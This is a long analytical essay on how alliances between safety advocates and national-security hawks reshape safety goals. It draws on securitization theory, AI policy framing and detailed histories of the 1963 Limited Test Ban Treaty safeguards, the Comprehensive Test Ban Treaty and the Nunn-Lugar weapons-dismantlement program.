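# Alliances between safety advocates and national security hawks, and what they do to safety goals

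## Why safety advocates and security hawks form alliances

Since the early 1960s, people and groups trying to reduce large dangers, such as nuclear war, epidemics, insecure software or advanced artificial intelligence, have often looked for allies among military officers, intelligence officials and hawkish politicians. These *safety advocates* mainly want to protect people in general, whichever country causes the danger or suffers from it. *Security hawks* are officials, legislators and experts who put national strength against rival states first. The two groups usually start from different aims, but they can still ask for the same law.

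Safety advocates and security hawks can support the same rule for different reasons. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) imagine a US government that orders leading AI companies to guard their models' weights more closely so that China cannot copy them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A security hawk supports the order because it protects an American lead. A safety advocate who does not care who leads can also support it, because fewer copies of a dangerous model mean fewer chances for terrorists or criminals to get one. The two would probably disagree if someone then proposed that American companies slow down, or that American and Chinese inspectors share what they know about dangerous models.

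The labels describe priorities, and many people belong to both groups. Jessica Tuchman Mathews's 1989 article "Redefining Security" urged Americans to count environmental damage among the threats to their nation. She worked at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank in Washington, reports that she had earlier served on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy.

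### What each side gains

Safety advocates tend to have a lot of knowledge and little power. They need legislative votes, money, access to decision-makers, and credibility with people who think they are naive. The *national security establishment*, meaning a state's defense and intelligence agencies with their laboratories, contractors and legislative committees, can supply all of these. In return it gets expertise, which matters most when a technology is new and the agencies employ few people who understand it. It also gets moral standing, because a program looks less like an attempt to get a bigger budget when physicians or scientists have asked for it.

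The best-known model of such an alliance comes from liquor regulation. Baptists lobbied for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted the same laws because they closed legal competitors for the day. The economist Bruce Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many regulations have both moral and commercial support of this kind. When he reviewed proposed rules for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of the costly ones.

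Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* described the division of labor more precisely. Baptists make the public moral argument for a law, then monitor its enforcement. Bootleggers quietly supply political resources. Neither contribution is enough alone. Bootleggers also care about details that matter less to Baptists. For example, they will support a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's most telling example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive devices that clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned low-sulfur coal. Producers of high-sulfur coal in the eastern United States celebrated, as did most environmental groups. Miners of low-sulfur western coal had no reason to celebrate, and in some cases neither did people who simply wanted clean air.

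So the wording of a measure should reveal more about an alliance than its title does, since the partners' interests differ in the details. Such measures will probably also last. Yandle observed that a rule produced by a hard-won political exchange is difficult to remove while both groups still vote for it. A later paper on the theory, *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), adds that the kind of moral argument that wins varies greatly from one presidential administration to the next. This gives advocates a continuing reason to restate their goals in the terms that the people in power prefer.

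The analogy is imperfect. Yandle's bootleggers act for profit and hide their involvement, while most security hawks believe in the danger they describe and talk about it openly, often more loudly than the safety advocates do.

In Yandle's account, the Baptists' goals also stay the same throughout. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied what happens when an institution takes in outsiders. His *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examines the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency set up to develop a poor region of the American South. Selznick used *co-optation* to mean bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking as a means of "averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*). An agency gains its critics' consent by giving them seats on an advisory board, where their voice may or may not carry any power. Outsiders can also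 change the institution. Selznick found that the established farm interests whose support the Authority needed shifted its agricultural program toward their own goals. An institution can also co-opt words, for instance by adopting the vocabulary of safety for a program it already wanted.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Hawkish allies also change how the public hears about a danger. The standard account of that change comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In *Security*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) used *securitization* to mean the process in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Most issues are never securitized. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, gives the example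 of road accidents, which kill more people each year than terrorism. The public takes the accidents as given, while governments have treated terrorism as a leading threat to society since September 11, 2001.

Someone with enough authority for a warning to carry weight, usually a minister, president or other member of the political or military elite, claims that a threat such as terrorism will destroy something of great value unless the state acts at once. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde treat this claim as a "speech act", the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that performs an action, as "I do" does at a wedding. The valued thing is the *referent object*. It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community, a local species or the planet's climate.

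The next element is the audience, which may be the voting public or a small circle of officials and legislators. Until the audience accepts the claim, the actor has made only a "securitizing move", which can fail. Acceptance makes possible the last element, exceptional measures that the usual procedures would have blocked or slowed. In the case of terrorism, these included mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and long wars. Ordinary political issues go through budgets, hearings and public argument, while securitization is, in the words of the 1998 book, "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

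The threats may still be real. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress, a successful securitization means that an audience found the portrayal of a threat persuasive, and a persuasive portrayal may be accurate.

Alliances between safety advocates and hawks depend heavily on the referent object, meaning who or what is said to be under threat. A *national framing* presents a danger mainly as a threat to one's own country, often from a rival. A *humanity framing* presents it as a threat to all people, including rivals; scholars call the large-scale version *macrosecuritization*. An engineered virus fits either frame, as a weapon that an enemy might release or as an outbreak that no state could contain. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a national motive can still serve everyone. They note that the United States gave up its biological weapons program to keep such weapons from spreading to its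 adversaries, and that the risk of biological attack fell for the whole world. The example is imperfect, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed but secretly kept a large program. They expect the opposite where states care most about beating a rival, and they cite Nathan Sears, who studied threats to humanity and attributes most failures of the humanity framing to great-power rivalry.

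Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde considered security "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics" (quoted in E-International Relations). Wæver had already given the reasons in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). A government that calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will block it, and the government also decides what counts as a security problem. Anyone who asks officials to treat a problem as a security matter therefore gives them control of it. Wæver compared pressing such a government for change to playing a game in which the opponent can rewrite the rules at any time.

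Wæver's main evidence came from communist Eastern Europe, whose rulers saw almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the state. Western supporters of détente, the policy of relaxing Cold War tension, tried to reassure those rulers enough that they would handle such contacts through ordinary negotiation. His slogan for this approach was "less security, more politics!" He conceded that it did not directly cause the revolutions of 1989, but thought it had softened the regimes beforehand.

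This was a presumption that allowed exceptions. The 1998 book calls desecuritization, the return of an issue to ordinary debate, preferable "in the abstract", as E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* notes. Some critics answer that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment. The disagreement has grown into a scholarly debate, which Nyman's *What is the value of security?* describes as an ethical one about whether, and how far, security is a good.

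### The quarrel over environmental security

At the end of the Cold War, many environmentalists began to describe pollution and deforestation as threats to national security. Wealthy foundations paid for conferences on the idea, and Congress adopted a $200 million proposal from Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research. In a 1990 journal article and a shorter 1991 version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that the whole approach was a mistake.

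He argued that environmental damage and organized violence have little in common. Disease and accidents also kill people, but nobody calls them threats to national security, and the term would become meaningless if it covered every cause of harm. Most environmental problems affect more than one nation, and they are rarely intentional, whereas wars are planned. Armies are also poorly suited to environmental repair, because they are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, while the work requires changing how ordinary people build houses, farm land and treat waste.

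Deudney understood that advocates wanted the language of security mainly for its urgency, but he warned that urgency fades and that crash programs are often bad. He cited the energy crisis of the 1970s, which led the United States to adopt a misguided plan for synthetic fuels and complicated price controls. He worried more that the language of security would encourage nationalism, which depends on a sharp line between friend and foe. Americans who saw deforestation as a security threat might resent Brazil for felling its forests and forget the centuries of felling in North America, which would make international agreements harder to reach. He wanted environmentalists to rely on motives of their own, such as health, beauty and concern for future generations.

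The practical reply to Deudney is that an urgent problem needs institutions with legal authority and the money to fund things like satellites, which values alone do not provide. Buzan preferred to treat the environment as an economic matter, but even he granted, in a passage Wæver quotes, that the security label is useful for "signalling danger and setting priority". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the related point that, on AI, a state can usually mobilize its own agencies sooner than it can start a multilateral effort. In the 1990s the Clinton administration did create such institutions for the environment. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, listed three: a directorate for global environmental affairs at the National Security Council, an office for environmental security at the Department of Defense, and an under secretary of state for global affairs. In 2009, CNAS took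 the government's adoption of the subject as strong evidence that Mathews had won the argument.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because new offices show that the institutions accepted the subject, not that the air got cleaner or deforestation slowed. Security institutions also had their own reasons to accept it. Wæver noticed that they had been suspicious of such topics in the 1980s and embraced them after 1989, when the old enemy was disappearing and their analysts needed work. The example CNAS chose against Deudney was indium, a metal whose scarcity could hamper American intelligence systems. An indium shortage may be a serious problem, but it is a problem of military supply, very different from the deforestation and climate change that Mathews had written about. CNAS had a stronger argument than Deudney about the armed interventions over pollution that he had feared. It thought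 Americans had little appetite for them after the Iraq war.

### Safety and security

English distinguishes *safety* from *security*, while some languages use one word for both, such as German *Sicherheit*. *Safety* means preventing harm, including accidental harm. *Security* means protecting against adversaries.

Better protection of model weights serves both safety and security, like a theater's back door that locks from the outside to keep thieves out but opens from the inside so that the audience can escape a fire. A chain across that door would also keep thieves out, but it could kill people in a fire. Secrecy is more often like the chain, because a flaw that officials hide from an enemy also stays hidden from the people who could repair it.

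Official documents reflect this difference. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded passages by theme in 25 texts on AI from American government bodies, technical organizations and the press. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for about 20 percent of the codings and militarization for less than 2 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, regulation accounted for about 3 percent and militarization for nearly 11 percent, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. Both documents treated AI as a matter of national security. These counts cannot show what either document caused, but they suggest that the office writing about a danger strongly influences how that danger is defined. In later years, the official meaning of "AI safety" moved toward security.

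### Five questions and a missing comparison

Alliances between safety advocates and hawks have produced treaties and weapons programs, sometimes in the same bargain. They are easier to compare by asking what the safety advocates wanted before the bargaining began, what they conceded for support, what their partners delivered, who controlled the resulting treaty, agency or licensing rule, and what "safe" came to mean to the people who ran it. The concessions may include money for a weapons laboratory, silence on some subject or a change of vocabulary. Partners may deliver less than they promised, and whoever controls the result can redirect it once the advocates have moved on.

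Even full answers to all five questions would not show whether an alliance was worth making, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. One rough comparison is the United States' effective response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reported that the political scientist Marc Levy suspected the response worked partly because the problem looked like a plain matter of public health and hazardous chemicals. He thought a security alarm might have drawn more attention to the costs of action and so made the problem harder to deal with.

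Ozone is only one success without hawks, and it proves little because it may have been an easier problem than most. Safety advocates also tend to seek out hawks after ordinary politics has failed them, so the causes that end in an alliance may be harder to begin with. An alliance may have got the best result available even when it achieved little, and a good result may have had other causes. Evidence from closer to the decision is better, such as vote counts before and after a concession or a wavering senator's account of what persuaded them to vote yes.

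## The 1963 test ban and the price of military consent

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is useful evidence because the American military put its conditions for accepting it in writing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Most campaigners had wanted to end all tests, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, had wanted to keep testing everywhere. The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that the government test aggressively underground.

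### Fallout and the demand for a ban

In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield equal to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, about a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive fallout drifted over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of its crew. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made and tested American warheads, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, though its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive metal that passes from grass to cows' milk to children's bones.

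In 1957 the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy. The next year the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and volunteers in St. Louis soon began collecting baby teeth so that scientists could measure the strontium in them. These campaigners saw fallout both as a danger in itself and as the most visible part of an arms race that might end in war.

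President Eisenhower's science advisers made a military case for a test ban. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that it expected the United States to lead the Soviet Union in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would preserve an American advantage. The panel also thought that monitoring stations, overflights and on-site inspections could police a ban, though it admitted that small underground tests would be hard to detect. Eisenhower had his own reasons for wanting a ban. He had complained in 1954 that the world thought Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and in 1958 he told Lewis Strauss, who had just stepped down as chairman of the AEC, that the agency's position offered nothing except an endless arms race.

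In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler called such experts an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. In his account, American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control around 1960, took it into the Kennedy administration and passed it to Soviet colleagues. Their main goal was to stabilize nuclear deterrence, and few of them expected to abolish the weapons. That probably made them easier partners for the Pentagon than Pauling was.

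President Kennedy worried most about the spread of nuclear weapons. He said in March 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and his administration especially feared a Chinese bomb. He also seems to have taken fallout more seriously than his advisers did. A note-taker at an April 1962 meeting about new tests in the Pacific recorded that everyone but the president seemed to consider radiation in milk "no real problem", according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

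### How many inspections

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a nuclear test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Distinguishing an underground test from a small earthquake was harder, since both shake the ground in similar ways. Inspectors might have to visit the site, and the experts left it unclear who would decide on a visit. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate.

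Almost at once, an Air Force office that tracked foreign tests reported new data from American underground explosions. The data seemed to show that the Soviet Union had far more small earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Geneva experts had assumed, so a ban would need more inspections. Soviet scientists challenged the numbers. The Air Force had in fact overestimated the earthquakes by a wide margin, but its work was so highly classified that nobody found the error for several years.

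For a time, the United States asked for 20 inspections a year, enough to check about a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 it wanted eight to ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and believed he was accepting an American proposal. He said the US negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The Soviet Union then kept its offer at two or three while the United States lowered its number. Kennedy privately authorized his negotiators to settle for five, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded that the United States and Britain formally proposed seven on April 1, 1963.

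A difference of a few inspections a year was hard to settle because both governments cared about more than seismology. Eisenhower had hoped that inspections would put "qualified observers" inside a closed society. Khrushchev called the inspectors spies and later wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. When American and British negotiators reached Moscow in July 1963, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators then turned to a ban that needed none and finished it in ten days.

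### What the Chiefs asked for

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, and few senators wanted to overrule the country's top officers on a question of nuclear strength. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already opposed a comprehensive ban inside the government. In a *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1963), they wrote that the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". They added that a treaty would not be in the national interest unless it set a threshold below which Americans could legally test.

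In a White House recording from July 9, which the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library released in 2007, Kennedy said that he did not mind who testified against a ban once he had presented his case. But he said "we would be in a terrible shape" if the Chiefs met, formally declared even an atmospheric ban a threat, and their finding leaked while his envoy was in Moscow.

The Chiefs supported the treaty in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, issued a week after the signing, partly because it might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and restrain the spread of nuclear weapons. Their most serious worry was "a euphoria in the West" that would make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defense. To reduce the risks, they asked for four *treaty safeguards*, which are military programs that a government promises to skeptics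 in return for their consent to an arms control treaty. Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy aide who had been at the Moscow talks, later called the safeguards a "high price".

The most important safeguard was a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests. Roswell Gilpatric explained the plans to Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, in the top-secret *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric) to the Chairman*. The Pentagon and the AEC would add higher-yield explosions and more elaborate experiments on weapons effects, including how well warheads withstand attack. The program also depended on how officials read the treaty, which forbade underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told White House staff that the success of treaties depended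 on their "artful interpretation". He wanted to keep the definition of an underground test vague because nobody knew what tests the country would need in ten years.

The Chiefs also asked the government to maintain modern nuclear laboratories with enough interesting work to attract and keep good scientists. Permission to test underground would have been of little use if the weapons designers had left. This safeguard gave steady funding to institutions whose leaders had fought the ban, but Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, kept attacking the treaty.

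Another safeguard kept the country ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty or if national security required it. The AEC and its successors maintained facilities in Nevada and Hawaii and on Johnston Island, along with ships, aircraft and a dedicated staff. The United States never used the program for an atmospheric test, and Burr and Montford estimate that it had cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total by the time Congress ended it in 1993.

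The last safeguard was better monitoring, which the arms controllers wanted as much as the Chiefs did. According to Gilpatric, the existing network had a 60 to 90 percent chance of identifying a five-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere over the Soviet Union or China. In the least favorable parts of the world, an explosion would have had to be 40 to 100 times larger to have the same chance of being identified. He described plans for more ground stations, better seismic equipment and underwater sensors, and possibly satellites. The purpose was to deter governments from cheating by giving them a good chance of getting caught.

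### What the safeguards bought

Kennedy turned the Chiefs' terms into a public pledge. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test* (1963), he gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four repeated the safeguards, and the rest addressed other concerns, such as whether the treaty limited the use of nuclear weapons in war (it did not) and whether it recognized East Germany. The New Zealand newspaper Press (1963) reported that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, had expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming some senators' fears. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

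The treaty received 14 more votes than it needed, so Kennedy may have conceded more than he had to. Administration officials had reported on July 21, three weeks before the Chiefs named their terms, that most key senators supported the treaty. But those senators had not yet heard from the Chiefs, and a finding against the treaty could have defeated it by changing only 15 of their votes.

The safeguards did not win over the firmest hawks. Russell still opposed the treaty, as did Frank Lausche of Ohio and John Stennis, who led the Senate's subcommittee on military preparedness. The Congressional Record (1963) reproduces a hearing in which Lausche took Secretary of State Dean Rusk through a long list of agreements that the Soviet Union had broken. Rusk conceded the history, but replied that others would probably detect a violation and that a quick breach would hurt Moscow badly around the world.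 The Federation of American Scientists made the related argument that a government wanting to test in a banned environment would probably leave the treaty openly, because hiding a useful test was so difficult and expensive. Senators who doubted such arguments but trusted the military probably gave more weight to the Chiefs' endorsement.

The safeguards may also have damaged trust in Moscow. The *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, from the papers of the Chiefs' chairman, Maxwell Taylor, discusses a possible tacit understanding with the Soviet ambassador that the United States would hold back on underground tests unless it decided that the Soviet Union had overdone its own. According to one record the writer had seen, the American diplomat Llewellyn Thompson had already told the Soviets this; according to another, he only could tell them. The writer thought that if Thompson had told them,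 the Soviets must have seen the safeguards as "a low blow". Meanwhile, a copy of the debate in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* file shows a senator thanking Kennedy for his assurance that no further concessions to Moscow had been "made or implied".

### Cleaner air and more underground tests

The treaty did a great deal for public health. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never tested in the atmosphere again. They had conducted 455 of the world's 528 atmospheric tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* (2025). France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the open air until 1974 and 1980, but together they averaged only about four tests a year, while the three signatories had averaged almost 40 a year between 1953 and 1958. Testing had nearly doubled the radioactive carbon-14 in the northern hemisphere's atmosphere by the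 mid-1960s, and the level then fell steadily as oceans and plants absorbed it.

Nobody knows how many lives the treaty saved. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The treaty came too late to prevent those deaths, but the estimate, which covers only one country, gives some idea of the harm that further decades of open-air testing could have done. Underground testing was much cleaner, though many explosions still leaked radioactive material into the air and contaminated the soil.

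The arms race looks very different. Subtracting the atmospheric tests from the yearly totals gives the number of underground tests before and after the treaty:

| | Underground tests to the end of 1963 | Underground tests from 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 2 | 494 |

The United States carried out about 45 tests a year from 1964 to 1970, all underground, nearly twice its average for all environments between 1951 and 1958. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development by making underground nuclear tests a routine event". Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, are slightly milder, writing that the treaty did not impede weapons development and merely drove it underground, as a concession to win the Chiefs' support.

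The American numbers fit the milder version better. The United States conducted 47 tests in 1963, nearly all of them underground, so underground testing was already routine before the treaty took effect that October. The change was much greater for the Soviet Union, which had barely tested underground before. The treaty also denied weapons designers some things they wanted. The Chiefs expected it to keep the United States from catching up with the Soviet Union in very large bombs, and to leave both sides with less knowledge of weapons effects and poorer missile defenses. Underground tests also cost more. The treaty made weapons development easier mainly politically, because testing no longer put strontium in children's milk. As Kimball and Boese observe, public pressure for a comprehensive ban weakened once the most visible part of the arms race had disappeared.

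Defenders of the bargain can answer that a comprehensive ban was not achievable in 1963. Khrushchev had refused even a single inspection. If he had agreed to five, the treaty would probably have failed in Washington, since the Chiefs had concluded on June 22 that a comprehensive ban without a testing threshold and adequate inspections was incompatible with national security, according to their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963). The safety advocates therefore did not give up a comprehensive ban to get the safeguards. They got a treaty that both governments would accept, and in return they accepted programs that made the next step harder.

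The ban both governments accepted was also close to what the testing establishment had proposed years earlier. In January 1959 John McCone, then chairman of the AEC, suggested banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the powers had agreed on verification. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him that this was politically impossible, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later objected that it would leave a loophole for new nuclear powers. Like Yandle's bootleggers, McCone could support a ban that let his agency keep testing.

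Campaigners had wanted people to be safe from fallout and nuclear war. Officials came to define safety more narrowly. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara assured senators that the treaty would maintain American nuclear superiority, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. By that standard, a treaty was safe if it allowed the country to keep improving its weapons.

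### The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

Each of the three original signatories could veto any amendment to the treaty, as *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains. In 1988 Mexico and five other countries proposed extending the ban to underground tests, but the attempt failed. A 1973 resolution in the U.S. Senate had already cited the country's commitment to negotiating a comprehensive ban and the great progress made in detecting underground tests. The monitoring safeguard had helped make that progress possible.

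The end of the Cold War brought the progress toward a complete test ban that these appeals had not. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty began in 1994, and the treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, has a worldwide monitoring system, and allows on-site inspections once it is in force.

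President Clinton made a bargain much like Kennedy's for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In 1995 he announced six safeguards, which again included strong laboratories, readiness to resume testing and better monitoring. He could not offer the laboratories more explosions, as Kennedy had, so he offered them *stockpile stewardship*, a large research program to maintain the existing warheads without explosive tests. Its scientists take apart aging warheads, simulate explosions on supercomputers, and run laser experiments and small tests that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. Clinton also promised to be prepared to leave the treaty if his officials could no longer certify a crucial type of warhead as safe and reliable.

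The chairman of the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty with these safeguards, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Only 48 senators voted for it, 19 fewer than it needed (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2013). Some opponents disliked any such limit on the United States, while others doubted that monitors could catch cheaters. Some also doubted that the aging stockpile would stay "safe, secure, and reliable" without tests, with "safe" now describing the warheads themselves.

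Stewardship was still young, and the directors of the weapons laboratories would not guarantee to the Senate that it would work. Their caution gave doubtful senators a respectable reason to vote no. The most influential skeptics in 1963 had immediately received the extra tests they wanted, while the skeptics of 1999 had to trust a research program that would take years to show results. Party politics also mattered, because Kennedy had Dirksen's support and Clinton faced a hostile Republican leadership. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the program has since succeeded well enough to remove the technical objection. But the laboratories kept the program even though the Senate had rejected the treaty, and the Obama administration promised them more money in 2010, when it needed votes for the New START arms treaty with Russia.

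As of October 2025, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty was not in force because it still needed ratification by nine states. The United States and China had signed but not ratified it, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Even so, according to the Arms Control Association, North Korea was the only country to have conducted a nuclear test since 1998, most recently in September 2017. At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

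## The Nunn-Lugar program to dismantle Soviet weapons

In November 1991 Congress agreed to spend part of the defense budget on destroying Soviet weapons. Arms control researchers had proposed the program, which became known as Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors. The Pentagon ran it and called it Cooperative Threat Reduction. In 1963, by contrast, the treaty safeguards had secured military support for a safety measure in exchange for more nuclear tests.

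### An arsenal in a collapsing state

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to seize power from the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union began to break apart. It had more than 11,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), and estimates of the whole arsenal ranged from 27,000 to more than 30,000. The long-range weapons were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The last three held the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world.

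Americans now worried less about a Soviet attack than about a loss of control. Leaders of the new republics or rogue commanders might take over weapons, thieves might sell them, and unpaid scientists might go to work for other governments. The Soviet Union had never kept a comprehensive inventory of its nuclear materials, according to *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2001). It had relied on isolated sites, guards and Communist control to protect them, and that control was failing.

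### From a Harvard study to a Senate vote

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, had funded research on avoiding nuclear war since 1983. Together with the MacArthur Foundation, it supported scholars at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution who were developing what they called cooperative security, in which former rivals would open their arsenals to each other and reduce them together. The Harvard group applied this idea to the Soviet collapse. *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991) described how control of the arsenal could break down and recommended that the United States pay to help secure it.

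Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had independently reached a similar view when he met Gorbachev in Moscow shortly after the failed coup. He and Les Aspin, his House counterpart, proposed using defense money to secure Soviet weapons. Their plan also covered humanitarian aid, the conversion of arms factories, the cleanup of military bases and housing for retired missile officers. Many in Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy, and the White House gave it little support. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it in mid-November.

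Six days later Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Ashton Carter, the director of the Harvard study, to a meeting with Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Carter presented the findings, then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' aides. Two days later he repeated the briefing for 16 senators over breakfast. Visiting Soviet experts gave senators the same warning. On November 25 the Senate adopted the proposal by 86 votes to 8. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion there change so abruptly.

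The new bill was narrower, and its sponsors described it differently. Congress enacted it as the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991, part of *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), a law about conventional forces in Europe. The act let the president move up to $400 million from other Pentagon accounts for "reducing the Soviet military threat". It put the Department of Defense in charge and barred any spending that the White House budget office did not count as defense. It also called for using American technology and technicians where possible. The act dropped factory conversion, base cleanup and officers' housing, and kept humanitarian aid only as a separate fund of up to $100 million for transporting supplies.

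One bill failed and another passed within two weeks, but the Harvard study's influence on that change is hard to isolate because Lugar's sponsorship, the narrower text and the Soviet visitors all arrived at about the same time. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a review of the program's origins, concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the foundations' research, though almost certainly not as quickly. Speed mattered because Congress was about to leave for the year and the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

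### How the program worked

The United States first negotiated an "umbrella agreement" with each country to settle the legal status of American personnel and the customs treatment of their equipment. Russia signed in June 1992, Belarus that October, Ukraine in October 1993 and Kazakhstan in December 1993. Further agreements covered individual projects. The Pentagon notified Congress at least 15 days before committing money to a project, and hired American companies to do the work. The recipient countries received equipment and services but very little cash.

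The program started slowly. President George H. W. Bush's administration doubted its value and spent less than $30 million in the first year. After three years the government had spent only about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had provided, and its authority to use $329 million had expired. The first deliveries included bulletproof blankets, canisters and better rail cars for moving warheads. The analyst Heather Wilson, whom Woolf quotes, wrote that American officials had compiled the list largely from "notions picked up from cocktail party conversation" with the Russian delegation. Work sped up after 1994, when the Pentagon set up an office to handle the contracts. Contractors then helped the four countries cut up missiles, blow up silos and dismantle submarines.

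Each year the president also had to certify that every recipient was "committed to" six things:

- spending substantial resources of its own on destroying weapons
- forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs
- not reusing material from destroyed warheads in new ones
- letting Americans verify the destruction they paid for
- complying with arms control agreements
- respecting human rights

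The words "committed to" gave presidents a lot of discretion. When Russia's compliance with the ban on biological weapons was in doubt, the Clinton administration could cite President Yeltsin's promises to resolve the problem. Belarus lost its certification for 1998 over human rights abuses, but its warheads had already gone to Russia.

### What it destroyed, and what would have gone anyway

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which took over the program in 1998, published these totals for January 2014:

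| Weapons | Deactivated or destroyed with the program's help |
|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads | 7,616 |
| Missiles | 2,531 |
| Launchers and silos | 1,187 |
| Bombers | 155 |
| Submarines | 33 |

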